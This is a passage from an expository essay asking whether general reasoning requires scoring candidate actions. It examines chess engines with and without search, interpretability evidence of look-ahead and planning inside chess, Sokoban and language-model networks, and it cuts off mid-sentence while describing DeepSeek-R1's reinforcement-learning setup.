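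A controller can have an explicit internal criterion, and adapt when it changes, without scoring candidates. Suppose the penalty on steering becomes four times as large, so that the total to minimize is the sum of x² + 4u² over time. The sampler uses the new penalty and finds the new best correction, −0.39x. The fixed formula keeps returning −0.618x, which makes the total penalty about 16% higher than it needs to be. But another controller could take the two penalty weights as inputs, solve the Riccati equation again in a few lines of arithmetic, and get −0.39x without rating any corrections. Anyone could change its criterion while it runs, so the sampler's advantage over the fixed formula doesn't depend on searching.

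This argument is limited because perfect efficiency is rarely possible. The structure of the boat's problem allows an algebraic solution, but the game about satisfiable formulas very probably has no such shortcut. To go straight to the answer in that game, a search would need to have the answer already.

### Habit with occasional comparison

A system can use different mechanisms in different situations. A courier could follow Cora's rules on ordinary days and use Ann's map to compare routes when something looks wrong. If following a habit takes 1 unit of effort, a comparison takes 100, and she needs the map on 5% of trips, she averages about 6 units per trip, instead of the 100 she would need if she compared routes every time. If she then adds what she found to her rules ("middle, unless the lane is shut"), she distills her own comparisons into habits and needs the map less often.

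Knowing when to stop and compare is the difficult part. A fixed rule, such as "use the map if the road looks unfamiliar", can trigger the switch without another comparison. But a habit can be wrong even when nothing looks unfamiliar. Cora drives to the market by habit, and when she discovers the closed lane, she is six minutes too late to switch to the 13-minute route on the map. A system that checks its habits more often catches more of these errors but saves less effort.

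Agents that score only some of their decisions complicate the dispute about whether scoring is necessary. This courier scores options on only 5% of her trips, but those are the unfamiliar ones, which are the ones general reasoning is about. Newell and Simon would have expected this, since they thought that a system searches when its knowledge runs out. An opponent can answer that the fallback need not be a comparison. The courier could derive a route backwards from the hospital, drive on and correct as she goes, or recall a similar closure. Each of these methods has worked where the problem had a convenient structure, where mistakes did little harm, or where someone had met a similar enough case before. A new city on a day with several closures may offer none of those advantages, and a defender of scoring can fairly ask what else she would do there.

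## Game-playing systems with and without search

Games are a good place to test how much comparing options helps, because researchers can turn off a strong program's search and measure how much worse it plays. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, outranked nearly all human players without searching a tree of moves, but it had no version with search for comparison. The best chess programs have versions with and without search.

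The measurements are Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent scores about 64% against them, counting a draw as half a point, and a player rated 400 points higher scores about 91%. Ratings from different pools of opponents aren't comparable.

### How tree search uses a policy and a value

AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, use a neural network with two outputs. One, the policy, gives each legal move a probability. The other, the value, estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

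The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network estimates that position's value, and the search adds the estimate to the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. On the way down, it always follows the move with the highest

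Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have reached the position. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, sets c to 1.5. Here is an invented position after 100 simulations.

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
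| Win a pawn | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Castle | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Advance a side pawn | 0.10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The policy gave winning the pawn a higher probability than castling, but the search has found good replies to it, so the next simulation goes to castling. If castling keeps its higher average, it will eventually receive the most simulations. Leela then plays the move with the most simulations, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. This meets all three conditions for scoring, because the program represents several moves, rates them by expected result, and would have allocated its simulations differently if the ratings had been different.

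The search also produces the training data. Leela's network learns to output a policy that matches each move's share of the simulations and a value that predicts the result of the game.

Braun trained a small network of this kind from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The network then played 100-game matches against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, which was limited to a fixed amount of search.

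| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way. The network is the same in every row, so the difference of nearly 1,600 points comes entirely from search during play. The first 100 simulations account for half of that difference, and each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Braun's network has only 6.3 million weights, and a larger one would probably make fewer mistakes for search to correct.

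### The DeepMind chess study

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion action-values, which estimate the chance of winning after each move. Computing them on a single processor would have taken 24 years.

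Their largest network is a transformer with 270 million weights. It takes a position and one legal move as input, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances. The average of the bands, weighted by these probabilities, is its estimate of the winning chances after that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the one with the highest estimate.

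The researchers then held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela in three versions each. "Value alone" means the program evaluates the position after each legal move and looks no further.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
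| Leela, value alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's 270M network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (its teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain this result, since fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the network's training data. The network learned much of what Stockfish computes, but it is rated 412 points lower, which means it can expect to score only about 9% against Stockfish. Leela with search is stronger still. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between the families, which differ in their training and in whether they see the earlier moves of the game.

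On Lichess, the network reached a blitz (fast game) rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations. People resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably, and most of its losses to programs resulted from a single blunder of this kind. This fits the absence of search, since tactical blunders have short refutations, which search is best at finding. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because nobody has evaluated them in slow games and online ratings run higher than over-the-board ratings.

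The network also had help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly winning positions. In these positions, several moves have estimates close to 100%, and the estimates don't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. Because the network keeps no record of its plan from one move to the next, it could switch between winning plans and sometimes draw or even lose. The researchers therefore added a rule. When the top five moves all had estimates above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. So accurate action-values aren't always enough to finish a game, because they can show that a move keeps a winning position without showing whether it brings checkmate closer.

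### Scoring moves without searching a tree

People call this network "searchless" because it doesn't build a tree of moves and replies, but it still compares options. It rates every legal move on a common scale and plays the one with the highest rating, so it passes the three-part test as clearly as Ben does with his card of journey times. It can also rate moves in positions it has never seen, whereas Ben's card covers only the roads listed on it. The network's strength therefore doesn't show that a system can play well without comparing options.

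A policy network playing without search is a better candidate for strong play without scoring. It runs once per turn and plays the move with the highest probability, and such probabilities don't count as scores by themselves. Leela's policy network was rated 2292, about the same as DeepMind's network at 2299. Leela's network may still compare moves internally, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead in it.

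The tournament also separates the benefit of one-step scoring from that of tree search. Rating the position after each move adds 215 points to AlphaZero's policy and 126 to Leela's. Replacing this with a 400-simulation search adds another 478 and 440 points, respectively. Searching through the replies therefore adds at least twice as much as one-step scoring, though it also takes more than ten times as many network evaluations.

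Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of 9 million weights to find out whether scoring is also easier to learn. With training data from a million games, a network that learned action-values solved 83.3% of the puzzles, one that learned position values solved 77.5%, and one that learned to name Stockfish's chosen move directly (behaviour cloning) solved 65.7%.

This result is weaker evidence for scoring than it appears, because the action-value network had more training data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so it provides about 30 action-values but only one best move. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 40 million examples for each network. The action-value network's lead over the position-value network disappeared, so the extra data explains that lead. It explains only part of the lead over the cloned network, which fell from 492 points to 252 in games between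 the networks. The position-value network was 264 points ahead of the cloned one.

The remaining gap may come from the labels, which name the best move but don't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost a queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a cloned network would largely catch up if it learned from Stockfish's preferences over all the moves, but they didn't test this. Leela's policy learns from something similar, the share of simulations spent on each move that the search explored substantially, and its rating suggests they may be right. If so, the cloned network is weaker because its labels are less informative, and its weakness is little evidence about whether a player has to score its options.

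### Stronger networks since 2024

A more recent Leela network allows a cleaner comparison. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer around the geometry of the board and trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played while searching 600 positions per move. They then had it choose moves in two ways, by policy alone and by rating the position after each legal move.

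| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270M network | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer, policy alone | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, rating each move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

The policy outplays DeepMind's network with less than a fiftieth of the computation, although it doesn't visibly score anything. Scoring each move makes the same network 92 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against its own policy. That is a modest gain for 20 times the computation. Tree search also remained useful with the better network. The network raised the strength of the full Leela engine, which uses tree search, by more than 100 Elo points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

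Miłosz and colleagues examined where this network's policy fails by giving it positions with a forced checkmate and letting it play its most probable move at every step. It completed 99.9% of the mates in one move, 92.6% of those in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. This decline is roughly what one would expect if a single run of the network had a limited ability to look ahead.

They also tried to improve the policy through self-play, without tree search in training or play. They argue that imitating a search, as Leela's policy had learned to do, is imperfect preparation for playing without one. The share of simulations a search gives each move is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and that player will reach positions a searching player would have avoided. After about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 93.9%.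 The best of many versions gained 17 ± 8 rating points.

As a control, they trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, the best result in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for ratings. In DeepMind's study, too, the 270M network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, yet its tournament rating was 171 points lower.

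In 390 positions, the original policy had given the right move a probability below 5%, and neither of the two main retrained versions found the move in any of them. Training on one's own games can only reward moves that come up in those games. A tree search avoids this limit because the second term in the formula keeps growing for a move the search has rarely tried, so the search eventually tries it.

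Miłosz and colleagues also examined six positions where the retrained versions corrected the original network's mistake. In five of them, the original network's value already favoured the winning move over the move its policy played, so comparing the values of those two moves would have found the win. Six selected positions are limited evidence, but they include concrete cases of a direct policy missing a move that scoring would catch.

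### Unfamiliar pieces, positions and goals

The results so far come from ordinary chess. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. Ruoss and colleagues entered their 9M network on Lichess, where it was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. This network scores every move, so scoring alone doesn't make skill transfer. A criterion learned from ordinary positions, as this one was, can be wrong in new ones.

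Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a more systematic test on a cloned network with 270 million weights. They removed from its training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position in which a player had two bishops on same-coloured squares. They also let the network output illegal moves.

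| Positions | Legal moves | Agreed with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions from games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights, with rooks, against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

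The low agreement with Stockfish's first choice in Chess960 is partly harmless, because a starting position has many good moves. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time. The network did fail on the boards full of knights, where it still followed the rules for moving the pieces but chose its moves very poorly.

The results in full games were similar. Mészáros and colleagues matched the network against Stockfish at five weakened levels. It finished 115 points above the third-weakest level in ordinary chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last in Horde, although it won 107 of its 500 games against a version of Stockfish built for such variants.

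On Lichess, however, the same network did no worse in Chess960 than in ordinary chess (1571 and 1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar patterns, so shuffling the starting position hurts both sides, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any position. This explanation is plausible and supports the view that search carries over to unfamiliar positions better than learned patterns do. But Stockfish also differs from the network in almost every other respect, so a more direct test would compare one network's Chess960 results with and without search.

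### Training longer or searching longer

Training and search both improve play, so a developer can trade one for the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones found that the trade-off follows a simple relationship, and that an agent with less training can compensate by searching more at each move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of these data, notes that every agent had trained with a search of 64 positions per move, so differences in search during training can't account for the effect.

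Jones had expected computation during play to help far less than the same amount of computation during training, and was surprised at how easily one replaced the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Whether amortisation saves computation depends on how often the training is used. Suppose some extra training takes as much computation as ten million searches and makes searching unnecessary. It breaks even after ten million moves, or about 250,000 games of 40 moves each. A chess program that plays online all day will eventually make that many moves, but a courier who visits a city once won't plan enough routes there to justify similar preparation. The more unusual a problem is, the less often preparation for it can be reused. This is a practical reason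 for a general reasoner to keep some form of search, or another way of working on the problem at hand.

But search during play doesn't always help with new problems. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game's dynamics. They varied its planning across a range of games and control tasks. In most of them, planning helped most during training, where it gave the policy better targets and more informative experience. Shallow planning often worked as well as deep planning. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search after training.

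When Hamrick and colleagues tested the agents on situations they hadn't trained on, search helped only slightly, and only if the learned model was very accurate. This weakens the case that search helps systems handle novelty. A system that has to learn its model is likely to have a poor one in unfamiliar situations, so its search would compare wrong predictions. Stockfish avoids this problem in Chess960 because its programmers gave it the exact rules. Hamrick and colleagues also suspect that many popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning. If so, search may have helped only slightly because the tasks were easy.

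### Fixed rules, a known goal and a teacher that searched

A network that plays master-level chess with a single run per move is a partial counterexample to the claim that reasoning requires scoring candidate actions, unless it compares moves internally. The counterexample is only partial because chess is one domain and none of these networks can take on a new goal while running.

Games also favour search in ways that most problems don't. The rules provide a perfect model of what each move does, and the result provides an undisputed criterion of success. Someone planning a seating arrangement or a medical study may spend more effort deciding what counts as a good plan than comparing plans. Even Stockfish had to be modified to play Horde, a chess variant in which White has no king, because the standard version is designed to checkmate a king.

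Every one of these chess networks learned from the output of a search, including the one that Miłosz and colleagues later improved without search. These results show how much of a search's output a direct policy can store, but they don't show that training could have reached the same strength without search at any stage. AlphaStar is better evidence on that point because it learned without tree search, although it started by imitating people, who may well have been comparing options.

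A closer test of general reasoning would be to explain a new game to a system just before it plays, then compare its results with and without search. Of these experiments, the one with Horde comes nearest, but nothing in the network's input indicated that the goal had changed.

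## What has been found inside trained networks

A chess network that outputs a strong move in a single run might have compared possible moves while computing it. Researchers can't tell from the output alone, so they examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from these activations, such as which way a box will move. If it does much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, the trained network has the information. A probe could find candidate actions, and even ratings of them, but it can't show that the network uses either. The network could compute ratings and then ignore them, like the courier who works out how long each road takes and then ignores the times.

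**Activation patching** tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two similar inputs, copies a few activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on something in those activations. **Ablation** is a cruder method that sets activations or connections to zero. Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so a good experiment also removes comparable parts for comparison. Both methods can miss information that the network stores in several places, because the remaining copies compensate for the lost one.

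Patching and ablation can show that a representation affects the choice. If they alter the representation of one candidate and leave its rival's alone, they can also show that the network represents both. It is harder to show that the network rates the candidates. An experimenter has to find a quantity that exists for each candidate, show that it tracks how good the candidate is by some standard, and show that changing it changes the choice.

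### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. This network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solves and a smaller version doesn't, because these are the most likely to need look-ahead. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

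The researchers paired each puzzle with a slightly altered position, chosen so that the alteration mattered a lot to the strong network's choice and little to the weak one's. They then patched one square at a time. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 37%.

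The researchers also found a route this information takes. A transformer moves information between positions, which here are squares, through components called attention heads. In one head, a single number controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, but setting this one to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect.

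Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. If the third move puts a rook on a square, the rook heads can compute what the rook attacks from there. Blocking those heads from using information from the square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles where the line continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe also correctly identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

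These results are good causal evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in hard tactical puzzles. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed somewhere other than the square the player had just moved to, which happened in only 17% of the puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, and they list as a limitation that they didn't test whether the network compares lines. Looking ahead doesn't require comparing options, since Dan does it while considering only one road.

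### Two lines of play at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed the missing question in the same network. Part of the study extends the earlier results to longer lines. The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it from the fifth, and weakly from the seventh in some puzzles. The seventh move seems to be about the limit, since a probe for it does only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network.

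To study alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles with two separate lines that the network rated about equally. The network had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each of the two first moves and at least 70% to what followed each. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

Patching the square where one line's first move lands consistently pushed the network towards the other line, and patching the square where the third move lands often did the same. So the network represents two candidate moves, apparently with some of what follows each, and both representations affect its choice.

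It is less clear that the network rates the two lines. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so lowering the preference for one move raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose two moves start at 50% each and patching lowers the preference for one of them by 1. The other rises to 73%, although the preference for it hasn't changed. The result could therefore come from two separate calculations that are combined only at the output.

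Still, a preference that depends on what a move leads to two turns later looks more like an estimate of the move's worth than a habit does. One could test this by varying how much the line wins, say a knight in one position and a queen in another, and checking whether the preference changes with it. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

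### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the computation through an entire Leela network, BT4. They trained simpler components to imitate each part of each layer using a dictionary of 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any square at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's knight is here". For a given move, they found the features whose removal most changed the move's probability and linked those that affected one another into what they call a reasoning pathway.

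The pathways for the network's top two moves were mostly separate. Of the features in either pathway, about 7% on average were in both, compared with 0.2% for features picked at random. The overlap was 1.6% when the network was confident and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. When the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features in its own pathway by 67% on average and those in the other pathway by 2%.

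Their main case study is a position where White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network finds 99.6% of such checkmates, but here it gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers then intervened in several ways.

| Intervention | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from registering that White's bishop covers h7 | 23.4% |
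| Push the same three features strongly the other way | 0.7% |
| Make the network register h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Erase the feature that registers White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The bishop and the rook directly affect whether the checkmate works, so these interventions show that the network checks some of the conditions for a particular candidate move. The g2 pawn appears to be irrelevant to the checkmate, and Lin and colleagues attribute its effect to the network giving too much weight to defence. On their account, the network represents the queen as protected when the pawn is in place, which makes the network less likely to move it.

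The separate pathways are further evidence that the network represents several candidate moves, and the interventions show that these representations affect its choice. However, the study doesn't identify a rating for each move. The value features it lists track the whole position. One, for example, is active across the whole board when the network predicts a win, but a single value for the position can't rank the moves available in it. If the pathways hardly interact, most of the competition between moves may happen in the final conversion to probabilities. The network would then compute support for each move separately, and it remains unclear whether the strength of that support measures the move's worth. The dictionary also misses some of what the network computes, which could include a rating.

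### How a Sokoban network makes a plan

The most detailed account of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, the DRC, to play it using only reward. The network runs three layers three times for every move and carries its activations over to the next move. It had no built-in world model or search, yet it rivalled systems that had both. It also solved more levels when given time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this behaviour as a sign of planning.

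Bush and colleagues found the plans using probes that predict which way the next box to leave each square will move. To test whether the plans affect the network's behavior, they built 200 levels in which the player can take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box can be pushed along either a short or a long route. By default, the network takes the short route. They then added activations representing "never" along the short route and activations representing movement along the long one. When they made this change at the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size.

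The plans therefore cause the behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates them is weaker and consists of examples. In some levels, the decoded plan starts with an attractive route that is blocked, then switches to a longer one that works. The examples don't show why the plan changes.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) counted a process as search if it generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value, a standard close to the three-part test. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found no sign that the network represented two plans at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search.

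*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, examines the network's weights, and its findings make that conclusion doubtful. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The team identified 59 of them as path channels, which hold the plan. A high number on one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous move lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

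The network begins a plan by marking a few squares next to each box and each target. Its weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two paths meet. The weights extend a path more strongly straight ahead than into a turn, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

Obstacles produce negative numbers. When a path runs into a wall, the same weights carry the negative number back along the path and erase the last part of it, which allows a weaker alternative to grow. To confirm this, the researchers forced the numbers at one wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, the same intervention in the channels for distant moves stopped the network from erasing a path in 85% of cases. The figure was 49% in the channels for imminent moves, which also use negative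 numbers for other purposes.

### Does a value choose between the paths?

When two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one wins. A small lead is enough. Suppose the two start at 0.52 and 0.50, and at each step both move away from the other by half the gap between them. The gap doubles every time, and after five steps the numbers are 0.83 and 0.19. (These numbers are invented, but the principle is the same.)

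Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active in the network at first, and then one shut down the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In 86% of trials, editing the box channels also made the network take a different action that the researchers had chosen. This is causal evidence that the network represents several candidates and that the strength of each determines which one it takes.

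Whether that strength is a rating depends on what it measures. It behaves somewhat like an action-value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and both effects spread along the path. But training deducts 0.1 points for every step, which an action-value would take into account, and the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The network usually selects short routes because their two ends meet sooner.

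The researchers showed this by filling in all but two squares of two routes for the network, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network took the longer route. When they left three squares unfilled on the long route and two on the short one, it took the short one.

A courier could choose a road in much the same way if runners left the hospital along every route at the same moment and she took the road from which the first runner arrived. She would normally find the fastest route without anyone measuring a time, though a runner with a head start could mislead her. It seems fair to call this scoring, because the order of arrival ranks all the roads by one standard. On that reading, the DRC passes the three-part test, though its criterion is crude and lies partly in the timing of the process. This may also be why the earlier value probe failed, since the network need not store a number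 for the value of a whole plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the DRC settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They point to its planning process and to a learned value that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The network represents the targets and plans towards them. But Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that the system explicitly represents, and the preference for short routes isn't represented anywhere, so that part of the claim depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly".

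The mechanism is well supported. It appears in four more networks trained from different random starts, and the competition between directions develops within the first 1% of training. But the researchers can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. The DRC's layers pass information between neighbouring squares, which suits this way of planning, so a different kind of network might learn something else.

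### What extra thinking time does

Guez and colleagues' original observation makes sense if the network builds paths gradually. Each operation extends a path by one square, so connecting a box to a target on the opposite side of the board takes several operations. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate. They also compared snapshots of the network from early in training and found that the probes could best read the plans of those that benefited most from waiting, though this is only a correlation.

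In the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues, having the network wait six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and waiting more than 16 steps reduced the gain slightly. In the levels that the network solved only after waiting, it typically failed without the wait because it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before it had computed whether that would block the other boxes.

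The network also learned to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in circles before a push that it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

None of this shows that the network uses the extra time to compare more plans. If it did, the extra time might help most on levels where a conventional search program has to examine many positions. The researchers checked this with A*, a standard search algorithm, and found no such relationship. That is weak evidence against conventional search, but it is consistent with a process that grows many paths in parallel.

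### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for planning in a language model, because a line that must rhyme is easier to write if the writer chooses the rhyme first. In 2023 Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that one can partly decode upcoming words from a language model's earlier activations. Jenner and colleagues point out that this work didn't focus on whether those representations influence the word the model writes next.

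Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether features for candidate rhymes influence what Claude 3.5 Haiku writes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

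The intervention shows that the model represents an ending in advance and that this ending shapes the words before it. The evidence that the model holds two endings at once is observational, but it is supported by the second ending taking over when the first is removed. The experiment doesn't show that the model rates the two endings. Both words rhyme, and the feature for one might be stronger only because that word is more likely in the context.

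Taufeeque and colleagues also caution that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt tested, while an analysis of the weights, like theirs, applies to every input. But their network has only about 1.3 million weights, and an equally complete analysis of a large language model would be far harder.

### An optimisation step inside the prompt

Language models can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. In two papers from 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can do this by optimising internally, in the basic case with a single step of gradient descent.

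Suppose the prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and the task is to predict y for x = 3. We can fit the rule y = wx by starting from w = 0 and reducing half the sum of the squared errors. The slope of this error at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

A simple attention layer gets the same answer without computing w. It multiplies the new x by each example's x, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these results to weight the examples' answers. The weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 6. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention networks on such problems, the networks came to behave much like this construction.

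"Optimisation" may be too strong a word here, because the same arithmetic describes a lookup that combines stored answers, giving more weight to examples that are larger and point in the same direction as the new case. Jenner and colleagues note that such studies use simple algorithmic tasks and networks trained specially for research, so they provide little evidence about what a language model does with ordinary text. Taufeeque and colleagues add that fitting a regression isn't agentic behaviour.

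Under the three-part test, the gradient step resembles the planner that improves a single plan by following a slope. It has a criterion, the squared error, but it adjusts one estimate of w without scoring alternatives. The estimate is also not an action, so a network that used such a step to estimate journey times from examples in its prompt would still have to choose a road.

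## How language models reason

Language models are the most general artificial systems, so they matter more here than networks that play one game. They are also harder to classify, because candidate actions could be compared in several places. The network could compare them within a single pass, before it writes the next token, or one after another in its chain of thought. Software could also draw many complete answers from the model and pick one, or have the model try several plans and keep the best result. The system as a whole may therefore score candidates even if the model doesn't score any within a single pass.

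Researchers know least about what happens within a single forward pass. One experiment showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent two candidate rhyme words before it writes a line, but didn't show that it scores them. A model's fixed number of layers also limits how long a calculation one pass can contain. The chain of thought is easier to study because anyone can read it.

### A trace that tries, rejects and retries

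Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 9, using each exactly once. It might write the following (the trace is invented, but reasoning models write many like it):

> Try 5 × 3 + 9 + 2. That's 26, two too many. Wait, I could subtract the 2 instead. That's 22, two too few. Start from 9 × 3 = 27. Taking away 5 leaves 22, and adding 2 makes 24. That uses all four numbers, so the answer is 9 × 3 − 5 + 2.

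The trace seems to pass the three-part test, since it contains three candidate answers, compares each with 24, and settles on the one that matches. But the third condition is causal, so reading the trace can't establish it. We would have to edit the text, for example by replacing "26, two too many" with "24, and that uses all four numbers", and let the model continue. If it stops and gives the first expression as its answer, the written rating controls the choice. If it rejects the false sum and carries on, a later pass has rated the candidate again. If it gives the same final answer whatever we write, the written ratings had no influence.

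Many chains of thought contain no search. A model that solves simultaneous equations by elimination can write a page of working without generating a second candidate answer. A long chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model scored candidate actions, and one has to look at what the steps do.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how such behaviour can arise. The company's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model that had previously learned only to predict text. The model worked on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, but not particular steps. The researchers didn't show the model any worked examples at this stage.

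For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the training method compares them with one another. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

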